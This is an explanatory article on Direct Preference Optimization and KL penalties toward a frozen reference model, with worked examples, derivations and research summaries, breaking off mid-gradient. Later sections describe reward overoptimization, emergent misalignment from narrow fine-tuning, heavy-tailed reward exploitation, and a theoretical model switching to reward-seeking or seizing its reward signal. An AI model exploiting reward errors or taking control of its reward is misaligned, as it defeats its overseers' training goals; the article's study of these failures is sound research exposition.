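# Fine-tuning a language model against a frozen reference model with log-probability ratios

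## What the method compares, and where it came from

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. It uses two copies of the model, one that changes during training and one that stays frozen. For each answer, the training code divides the probability the changing copy gives it by the probability the frozen copy gives it. Training raises this ratio for the better answer relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the standard way of tuning chatbots. Researchers have since developed related losses, including some that need only bad answers.

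### How a model scores an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the answer so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

The same model can also be used to compute the probability of an answer that someone else wrote. The program feeds the finished answer into the model, reads off the probability of each token given everything before it, and multiplies these probabilities together. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, its probability is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18.

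These products shrink quickly as answers get longer. A 200-token answer in which each token has probability 0.5 has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which is awkward to store and even harder to compare. Software therefore adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. For the three-token answer, the natural logs are −0.693, −0.916 and −0.105, and their sum, −1.71, is the log of 0.18. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the answer.

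Log-probability alone is a poor measure of an answer's quality. The 200-token answer has a log-probability of −139 mostly because it is long. Rare names and unusual phrasing also lower the log-probability, whether or not the answer is good.

### From raw text to pairs of answers

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing time. The model learns to predict the next token over an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining took about 47 of the 56 days needed for its 32-billion-parameter model, on a cluster of up to 1,024 GPUs. The pretrained model continues text plausibly, but it isn't yet much of an assistant. It may follow a question with a list of further questions, because that is also a plausible continuation.

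Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with that by raising the log-probability of every token in example answers written by people or stronger models. Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.3 million examples for their 7B reasoning model.

SFT trains a model to imitate every answer in the dataset, so the only way to discourage a bad answer is to leave it out. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant, which should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but shouldn't make them. They also point out that people often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer.

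A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a dispreferred answer y_l, where w and l stand for "win" and "lose". People originally labeled which answer was preferred. Rafailov and colleagues trained on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic with 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two answers and a human choice between them.

In recent work, a model usually determines which answer is preferred. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling 32 answers to each prompt from the SFT version of AMALIA, a model for European Portuguese, scoring them with a separate reward model, and keeping the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, collected answers from 24 models with between 0.5 and 675 billion parameters and had a large judge model grade each answer for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following.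 The pairs for the Olmo 3 reasoning models were labeled without grading, with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's answer always preferred to the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's answer. This assumes that the larger model's answer is better, so some of the pairs are presumably the wrong way round.

When Ettinger and colleagues continued SFT on the large Qwen model's answers, their model got worse. The same answers became useful when each was paired with a worse one, which is decent evidence that the contrast carries information of its own. Rafailov and colleagues had seen a milder effect in 2023, when further fine-tuning on only the preferred summaries in a summarisation task brought no significant improvement over the SFT model.

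### The Bradley-Terry model

Two people who read the same pair of responses often disagree about which is better. In a human study by Rafailov and colleagues, raters who compared DPO summaries with summaries from a reinforcement-learning baseline agreed with each other only 65% of the time. A training method therefore needs some account of how the quality of a response, which can't be observed directly, leads to inconsistent choices.

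Nearly all work in this area borrows one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every answer has a score r, which the literature calls its reward, and the chance that one answer wins depends on the difference between the two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

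Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the predicted preference, so the data can only determine differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. The preference model also rules out cycles. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. But when people's tastes differ, a majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and then no set of rewards fits.

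Fitting rewards to labelled pairs means finding the scores that make the observed choices as likely as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log σ(r_w − r_l) over the pairs. When the two rewards are equal, the loss on a pair is log 2, or about 0.69. It falls towards zero as the preferred answer's reward, r_w, rises further above the rejected answer's reward, r_l. In RLHF the rewards come from a separate neural network. DPO uses the same loss, but takes the reward from the language model itself.

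### What the frozen copy is for

The language model under training is the trained model, π_θ. The frozen copy is the reference model, π_ref; its weights never change, and its only job is to supply log-probabilities. The quantity that connects the two is the log-ratio of an answer:

log-ratio = log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

The log-ratio is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. The method multiplies the log-ratio by a constant β and uses the result in place of the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss.

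A small example helps here. The prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and only three answers are possible: A is "Canberra", B is "Sydney", C is "Melbourne". The training data contain one pair, in which A is preferred to B. After a few steps the numbers might look like this:

| Answer | Probability under the reference model | Probability under the trained model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Canberra (preferred) | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.288 |
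| B, Sydney (dispreferred) | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.105 |
| C, Melbourne (in no pair) | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.288 |

The loss depends on the gap between the first two log-ratios, which is 0.393. At the start of training both copies were identical, so every log-ratio was zero, and so was the gap. The loss falls as the model shifts towards the preferred answer and away from the dispreferred one, relative to the reference model. It doesn't depend on which answer is likelier overall, so it has gone down even though "Sydney" is still the likelier answer.

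*MINT* (2026) describes a DPO run on emotional-support conversations in which the loss on held-out pairs fell from 0.69 to 0.34. The starting value is log 2, the loss of any model that is still identical to its reference. The final value corresponds to a probability of roughly 71% for the labelled choice on a typical pair.

The method uses a frozen copy, rather than just raising log π_θ for good answers and lowering it for bad ones, partly because raw log-probabilities are lower for answers that are long or contain rare words. This happens under both copies, so subtracting one log-probability from the other removes most of the effect. At the start of training, a 200-token answer and a three-token answer both have a log-ratio of exactly zero.

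The log-ratio also makes it possible to limit how far training pushes an answer. A log-probability has no lower bound, so a loss that only pushes one down can keep falling forever. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tried such a loss on text that a model was supposed to forget. The model soon lost its general abilities and began to produce gibberish. The log-ratio measures how far each answer has already moved from the reference model, so the loss can push less on answers that have moved far enough.

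Papers often call the reference "the pretrained model", by which they usually mean the SFT checkpoint rather than the raw product of pretraining. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model as the reference when they have one. Otherwise, they first make one by fine-tuning on the preferred answers, as they did for the Anthropic dialogues. *OffSeeker* (2026), a paper on training research agents, likewise describes DPO as keeping the model near "the reference SFT policy" ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model). Zhang and colleagues write of removing data from "the pre-trained model", but in their main benchmark that model has already been fine-tuned on the biographies it must forget. In such passages, "pretrained" is best read as "trained before this stage began".

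### From RLHF to DPO and its relatives

The comparison with a frozen copy is older than DPO. Natasha Jaques and colleagues used it in 2017, when they tuned sequence-generating networks by reinforcement learning and penalised drift from the original network. Rafailov and colleagues trace the RLHF pipeline for language models to Ziegler and colleagues (2019). The pipeline has three phases: SFT, then training a reward model on human choices between pairs of sampled answers, then reinforcement learning against that reward model. In the last phase, the usual implementation subtracts β times each sampled answer's log-ratio from its reward, which lowers the score of answers that the tuned model makes more probable than the reference model does. The subtracted term is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

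RLHF worked, but it was hard to run because it needed several models in memory and fresh samples throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues called it "complex and often unstable". In 2023 they showed that, in theory, one can optimise the same penalised objective by minimising a simple loss on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling during training.

Rafailov and colleagues ran fairly small experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's output beat the human-written summary about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm. Human raters comparing the two methods directly chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. The comparison on dialogue is weaker, because the researchers could not get the public PPO model they tested to beat Pythia-2.8B, the untuned model their DPO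 run started from. They used a rough proxy for PPO instead, the best of 128 sampled answers as picked by a reward model. The results show that a much simpler procedure was competitive with reinforcement learning, but not that DPO beats well-tuned reinforcement learning at scale.

Negative-only forms appeared in 2024. Zhang and colleagues were working on unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular training data. In that setting, there may be no better answer to replace the unwanted one, so they deleted the preferred answer's term from the DPO loss and called the result Negative Preference Optimization (NPO). They name two methods from the same year with similar formulas: Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from answers individually labeled good or bad rather than from pairs, and Distributional Dispreference Optimization.

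Recent published recipes use DPO as one of several training stages, in varying order. Ettinger and colleagues put it between SFT and a final round of reinforcement learning, with one pass over 150,000 to 260,000 pairs. For their 7B reasoning model, this stage raised the score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 57.6 to 62.7 but lowered the score on the easier MATH benchmark from 94.4 to 92.4. *Ministral 3* (2026), from the company Mistral, documents an online version, in which the model samples two answers as it trains and a reward model ranks them. Mistral applies DPO after SFT in its ordinary chat models and after reinforcement learning in its reasoning models. Xu and colleagues also run it after reinforcement learning. They used online DPO alone for their 8-billion-parameter model, but the same recipe made the 70-billion-parameter model's answers short and brittle, so they trained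 that one on a fixed set of pairs first. Over the whole preference stage, the average on their development benchmarks rose from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger.

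## The KL penalty and the model it aims at

RLHF and DPO aim at the same model, the one with the highest reward after the KL penalty. An exact formula gives that model for any reward function.

For a prompt x, the objective is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y sampled from π

The first term is the average reward of the model's own answers. The second is β times the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio over those same answers:

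KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every answer, and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logs. The penalty subtracts β points of reward per nat, so at β = 0.5 an extra nat of divergence improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than half a point. Some papers use the inverse of β. For example, *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) writes the weight as 1/γ, so β = 0.5 corresponds to γ = 2.

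The penalty averages over the trained model's answers, not the reference model's, so it treats dropping an answer differently from adding one. If the trained model stops giving an answer that the reference gives 10% of the time, and the other answers become proportionally more likely, the divergence is only about 0.1 nats. But the divergence is infinite if the trained model starts giving an answer to which the reference assigns zero probability.

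### Deriving the optimum

The model that maximises J is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

To get the target model, we multiply the reference probability of each answer by exp(r/β), which is large for high-reward answers, especially when β is small. The results no longer sum to one, so we divide them by their total, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), which depends on the prompt but not on any particular answer.

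The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a version of it. Take logs of the formula and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Now substitute this for r in the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique maximiser, and its score is β log Z(x). Maximising reward with a penalty for moving away from the reference model is therefore the same problem as minimising this divergence from π*.

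Computing π* directly is infeasible for real text because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible answers of 200 tokens. Reinforcement learning avoids the sum by adjusting the model on sampled answers, and DPO avoids it by comparing two answers to the same prompt, which cancels Z(x).

### The three answers in numbers

In a second version of the question about Australia's capital, the reference model is more confidently wrong than before, giving "Canberra" a probability of 0.2, "Sydney" 0.7 and "Melbourne" 0.1. The reward model scores Canberra 1 and the other two 0. Melbourne appears in no preference pair, so its score is an extrapolation.

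| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Canberra (good) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| B, Sydney (bad) | 0 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| C, Melbourne (never compared) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| KL from the reference, in nats | | 0 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

At β = 0.5, the multiplier is e² ≈ 7.39 for Canberra and e⁰ = 1 for the other two. The products are 1.478, 0.7 and 0.1, which sum to Z = 2.278. Dividing each product by Z gives the probabilities in the table.

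The optimum scores 0.65 − 0.5 × 0.47 = 0.41, which is higher than two alternatives. A model that never moves from the reference has an average reward of 0.2 and no penalty, so it scores 0.20. A model that always answers "Canberra", the right answer, has a reward of 1, but its divergence is log(1/0.2) = 1.61 nats. With β = 0.5, it scores 1 − 0.5 × 1.61 = 0.195, slightly worse than the untrained model.

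For a given β, the change in the ratio of two answers' probabilities from the reference depends only on the difference in their rewards. Sydney and Melbourne have equal rewards, so Sydney is seven times as likely as Melbourne under the reference and at either β. Both lose probability only because Canberra gains it. Raising β moves the optimum closer to the reference, and at β = 1 Sydney is still the most likely answer even though the reward model scores Canberra higher. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches a model that always answers "Canberra".

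### The reference model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model supplies the prior probability of each answer, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence for it, and π* is the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of Canberra against everything else are 1 to 4. At β = 0.5 the evidence favours Canberra by 7.39 to 1, so the posterior odds are 7.39 to 4, which again gives a probability of 0.65.

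On this reading, β sets how much weight to give the reward. At β = 1, one point of reward multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and at β = 0.1 it multiplies them by about 22,000. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the update as modest when the penalty is strong, while a very weak penalty amounts to treating the reward as certain.

Filtering samples from the reference model gives the same posterior without any training. If we draw 1,000 answers, keep every "Canberra", and keep each of the others with probability e⁻² ≈ 0.135, we are left on average with 200 Canberras, 95 Sydneys and 14 Melbournes, so 65% of the remaining answers are "Canberra". Korbak and colleagues discuss filtering as one of several ways of approximating a posterior during generation. They also describe a special case in which the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1. The optimum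 is then the reference model conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for fine-tuning. Maximising reward without the penalty makes models degenerate, whereas Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a different divergence from a target and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, works about as well as reinforcement learning with the penalty. They infer that the divergence accounts for the success. That seems right as an explanation of why the outputs stay fluent and varied, but we learn less from it about whether the target is good, because the target is a posterior and its quality depends on its prior and evidence. They concede that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on settings such as β and doesn't explain why Bai and colleagues (2022) found reward growing roughly in line with the square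 root of the KL divergence.

### Why stay close at all

Without the penalty, the model that maximises reward gives only the highest-reward answer. A request for a short story would get the same story every time, though this does no harm when a question has one correct answer. Korbak and colleagues cite reports of falling fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation, among other tasks. They stress that this collapse onto one answer doesn't depend on a faulty reward, because maximising even a perfect reward function alone puts all the probability on the highest-reward answer.

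The reward is also faulty in practice, because a reward model is trained only on the kinds of answers in its training pairs and its scores for very different text are unreliable. Rafailov and colleagues give two main reasons for the penalty: it keeps the trained model's answers in the range where the reward model is accurate, and it keeps them diverse.

To bound how far a model trained on estimated rewards falls short of the best one, theorists assume a related requirement called a coverage condition. It says that no model under consideration makes any answer more than C times as likely as the reference does, for some constant C. If every possible model is under consideration, including one that always gives the reference's least likely answer, then the reference must give every answer a probability of at least 1/C. In the Canberra example, C would have to be 10, because the reference gives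 Melbourne a probability of 0.1. For long texts, C would be enormous. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* uses a weaker condition that applies only to models within a fixed KL divergence of the reference, where C can be smaller. In the Canberra example, the optimum at β = 0.5 makes no answer more than 3.2 times as likely as the reference does.

Under the formula, an answer with zero reference probability also stays at zero, whatever its reward. This rules out few bad answers, because language models give almost nothing a probability of exactly zero, and the exponential multiplier can make a tiny probability large. Suppose an absurd answer has a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 5 points above everything else. At β = 0.1, its multiplier is e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) times that of the other answers, so it gets 98% of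 the probability in the optimal model.

### What the penalty did in Gao's experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a model is heavily optimised for an imperfect reward. Human raters would have been very expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, of which they held back a tenth for testing. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised GPT-3-style language models against a proxy and tracked the gold score, using both PPO and best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n sampled answers.

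The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

Here a describes the initial gain and b how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. (Gao and colleagues call these α and β, but their β is unrelated to the penalty weight.) The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. Both curves are empirical fits with no derivation, and the reinforcement-learning one can't be right near d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite. The best-of-n form did, however, fit data that wasn't used to choose it. Gao and colleagues chose it from data with n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats) before they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about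 10 nats).

Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so their gold scores took longer to fall. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect, since gold scores for models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still describes this work as its closest empirical precedent, but notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of preference data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement-learning curve to DPO-type methods.

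Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in all their reinforcement-learning runs except one set, where they varied it. In that set, a penalty raised the proxy score that a model reached at a given divergence but made no measurable difference to the gold score, so it widened the gap between the two. Penalised runs followed the same gold curve as the others but stopped at a lower divergence, so the penalty worked like early stopping.

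This makes sense given the formula for π*. The penalised optimum has the highest proxy reward of any model whose divergence from the reference is no greater than its own. The formula doesn't include true quality, so there is no reason to expect a more efficient use of the divergence to improve quality rather than exploit the proxy's mistakes. The coefficient β only sets a stopping point. That is still useful, because a real run has no gold score to show where the peak lies, but it makes the choice of β partly a guess about how far to trust the reward model.

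There are three reasons to be cautious about this result. Gao and colleagues warn that it could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO also implicitly penalizes departures from a recent version of the model, which slows drift from the starting point even when the explicit penalty is zero. The gold standard was another neural network, so the experiment leaves out the mistakes of human labellers. *Conditioning Predictive Models* nonetheless reaches the same practical conclusion, that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping training at a chosen KL divergence.

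Divergence is also a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. PPO used far more of it than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting either score, while a small, targeted change could alter behaviour substantially within a tight limit.

### Holding a model to a safe reference

A KL penalty can also protect good behaviour that the new training data would otherwise erode. In 2025 Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write code with hidden security holes may suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question. This is a problem for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because the customers' data may look harmless.

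Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested several remedies, including a KL penalty towards the original, safe model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly harmful answers (code, legal, medical and security), with 5,400 training examples in each. The loss was the ordinary SFT loss plus λ times the KL divergence, with no reward term. They computed the divergence on the training texts rather than on fresh samples from the model. GPT-4o-mini then judged the models' replies to general questions unrelated to the training data.

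At λ = 0.1, the penalty cut the rate of misaligned general replies by 90% to 92% on all four datasets. On the legal data, the rate fell from 25.3% to 2.2%. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the reductions ranged from 86% to 100%. Each figure comes from a single run.

The trouble is that the penalty doesn't distinguish the unwanted change from the wanted one. Kaczér and colleagues also measured how often the model gave harmful answers within the trained domain. They wanted that rate to stay high, as a sign that the model could still learn the narrow task it was set. For the medical data:

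| λ | Misaligned general replies | Harmful replies in the trained domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.8% |

No value of λ removed the general misalignment while leaving the narrow behaviour intact. The closest result was on the code dataset, where λ = 0.03 reduced the general misalignment rate from 4.0% to 0.5% and barely changed the in-domain rate.

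The penalty impaired learning on some harmless tasks but not others. In one task, the model had to simplify arithmetic expressions in which the operators had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign meant "multiply" and vice versa. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% accuracy, while fine-tuning with the penalty reached 0%. Results were similar on two harder versions of the swap. With the operators' normal meanings, the penalised model did better than the unpenalised one (48% against 37%). The penalty also did no harm on questions in Faroese, which the original model always got wrong (44.6% with the penalty, 41.6% without).

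This is roughly what one would expect from a penalty that grows with each departure from the reference. An instruction-tuned model's predictions are presumably much more confident about the meaning of a plus sign than about Faroese, so unlearning the first increases the penalty more than learning the second. Nobody has tested that explanation, though, and Kaczér and colleagues leave open how much the penalty hurts performance on realistic tasks.

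In another experiment, reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66% to 91% with no penalty. With the penalty, accuracy reached 88% at β = 0.1, 78% at β = 0.3 and only 61% at β = 1, which is worse than no training.

For providers, they prefer mixing in about 5% of ordinary instruction data, chosen because misaligned models assign it much lower probability than the safe model does. This cut general misalignment by about 94% on average in the smaller model and left the harmless tasks largely unaffected. They also report a finding by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that a small amount of further training without the penalty is enough for the misalignment to spread. The penalty acts only while it is part of the loss, so a customer who can keep training elsewhere can undo its protection.

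### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

Choosing β well and optimising carefully may not prevent these problems. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for some kinds of reward error, even keeping the divergence close to zero does not protect against them. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The reward is modelled as true utility plus an error, and the argument depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−kt) with k > 0. If rewards under the reference model are heavy-tailed, fine-tuning can raise the total probability of all answers with a reward above some huge t to c/t, where c is a positive constant. Those answers then contribute at least c to the average reward, however large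 t is, while the KL divergence from the reference model shrinks towards zero as t grows.

For example, if the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ and c is 10, then at t = 1,000 the modified model gives extreme answers 1% of the time and diverges from the reference by about 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000 it gives them once in 100,000 answers and diverges by about 0.0003 nats. The average reward rises by roughly 10 or more in both cases. With an exponential tail, e⁻ᵗ, the same modification would produce a divergence of about 10 nats no matter how large t was.

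If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a model can have an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence from the reference. Such a model gives ordinary answers nearly all the time, so its average true utility is no better than the reference model's, provided that true utility is light-tailed. The formula for the optimum also fails, because Z(x), the average of exp(r/β) under the reference, is infinite at every β.

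Kwa and colleagues also show that loosening the penalty raises true utility without limit if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit. To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models. On 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat, the scores of the 7-billion-parameter Starling reward model looked approximately normal, hence light-tailed. An adversarial search for high-scoring token sequences found only modest rewards, for text that Llama would almost never write. Giving the best of these sequences 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A bounded reward would also rule the problem out, but clipping a stock-trading system's rewards, for example, would leave it no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

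A further reply is that the theorem proves such models exist, not that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues accept that with a fixed β the outcome depends on the training dynamics, and that reward and divergence will more likely grow together. They are more worried about the common practice of adjusting β to hold the divergence at a fixed value. They argue informally that a model with a capped divergence can still gain reward by making its rare bad answers more extreme, and can offset the added divergence by letting the quality of its normal answers slip.

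Current evidence suggests that heavy tails are more a risk for future reward functions than an explanation of past failures. But light tails don't guarantee safety either. Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall even though open reward models appear light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that this is because errors and quality aren't independent. If large errors occur only on mediocre answers, for instance, the highest-scoring answers will be mediocre, however light the tails.

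### A reference that only imitates

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) locate the weakness in the reference model, which only imitates the humans we trust by learning from their text. A KL penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference model, but this doesn't guarantee that it stays close to how those humans would behave.

If humans never take a certain action and the imitator gives it a 1% chance, the divergence of the humans from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual measure. A trained model that also takes the action 1% of the time can have zero divergence from the imitator, but its divergence from the humans is infinite. Imitation training can't be relied on to fix this, because it mainly penalises a model for missing things that humans do and barely penalises it for leaving a little probability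 on things they never do.

The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator, a Bayesian mixture of all computable programs that gives shorter programs more weight. For any program in the mixture that imitates humans well, another behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then pursues maximum reward. The two have made the same predictions so far, so past data does not change their relative weights. If the second program is longer by Δ bits, its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first. A trained model can therefore switch to near-optimal reward-seeking after the event, with a total divergence from the imitator of roughly Δ bits over the rest of its existence. If Δ were 100 bits, that would be 69 nats, or 0.00007 nats per token over a million tokens.

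More data hardly helps. It makes unprecedented events harder to describe, which raises Δ, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this growth is slower than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets. They also assume that near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example because a capable system could achieve it by taking control of its reward signal.

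Real language models aren't ideal Bayesian mixtures, so the argument may not apply to them directly. But when Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a model by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty towards Mixtral-8x7B, they found that the base model kept some probability on simple behaviours and that the fine-tuned model exploited this. They call the result bad but not catastrophic, and wrote in 2024 that the systems of the time were too weak to show the full failure. A one-off divergence of 69 nats would be enormous for a single chatbot answer, since Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments went no further than about 10. The argument is strongest for systems that act over long periods, where a limit on total divergence loose enough to allow useful work may also allow the switch.

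Bounding the reward answers the heavy-tail argument but not this one, because the utilities in the theorem already lie between 0 and 1. Cohen and colleagues don't think another distance would do better either. Total variation adds up plain differences in probability, so a limit on it treats a rise from one in a billion to 1% the same as a rise from 1% to 2%. The KL divergence is nearly 40 times larger for the first. Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference instead, to an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what the humans would do. In theory this avoids the problem, but the exact version, like the Bayesian mixture, is impossible to compute, and they had no way to test an approximation.

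## The loss on pairs of answers, step by step

RLHF starts from a reward function and searches for the model that maximises it under the KL penalty. DPO works in the other direction, from a model to a reward function for which that model is optimal under the same penalty. Every model has such a reward function, so the training code can compute it, compare it with the preference data, and adjust the model until the two agree.

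Taking logs of the formula for the optimum, as in its proof, gives the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The first term is easy to compute for any answer, since it needs only two log-probabilities. The second is the infeasible sum over all possible answers. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. For two answers to the same prompt,

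r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log( π\*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π\*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )

because β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. If the answers belonged to different prompts, x₁ and x₂, the difference would still contain β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂), and the method would be stuck.

It helps to regroup the four log-probabilities by model. The margin of the trained model is Δ_θ = log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x), and the reference margin Δ_ref is the same difference under the reference model. Putting the trained model in the place of π\* and the reward difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

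L = −log σ( β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref) )

Training minimises the average of this loss over the dataset. The relative margin, Δ_θ − Δ_ref, is how much further apart the two answers' log-probabilities are under the model being trained than under the reference model.

Z(x) also cancels for rankings of more than two answers. Rafailov and colleagues derive the loss for the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: first the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. Each choice is among answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels every time.

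### What the model implies about reward

The term β log(π_θ/π_ref) is the implicit reward. Its form is constrained because π_θ must be a valid probability distribution, but Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function has an equivalent in this form, provided that the reference model gives every answer some probability. Subtracting β log Z(x) from a reward function produces that equivalent. The subtraction shifts the rewards of all answers to a prompt by the same amount, so it changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal model.

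In the Canberra example, the reference probabilities are 0.2 for Canberra, 0.7 for Sydney and 0.1 for Melbourne, and the rewards are 1, 0 and 0. At β = 0.5, β log Z is 0.41. The implicit rewards of the optimal model are therefore 0.59, −0.41 and −0.41, and Canberra's is still 1 higher than the other two.

In this sense, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, provided there is enough data. Suppose the dataset compares only Canberra and Sydney, and 73% of labellers choose Canberra, as a reward gap of 1 predicts. The average loss is then lowest for any model that makes Canberra 2.11 times as likely as Sydney. The optimum from the formula does this with probabilities of 0.65 for Canberra, 0.31 for Sydney and 0.04 for Melbourne. So does a model with probabilities of 0.20 for Canberra, 0.095 for Sydney and 0.70 for Melbourne. Only comparisons that involve Melbourne could distinguish these two models.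 RLHF also has to extrapolate to Melbourne, but its KL penalty includes Melbourne whenever the model gives that answer.

### The gradient and its weight

Training follows the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights increases the loss fastest. The derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u), and here u = β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref). The reference margin is a constant, so it has no gradient of its own. That leaves

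∇L = −β · σ(−β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)) · [ ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ]

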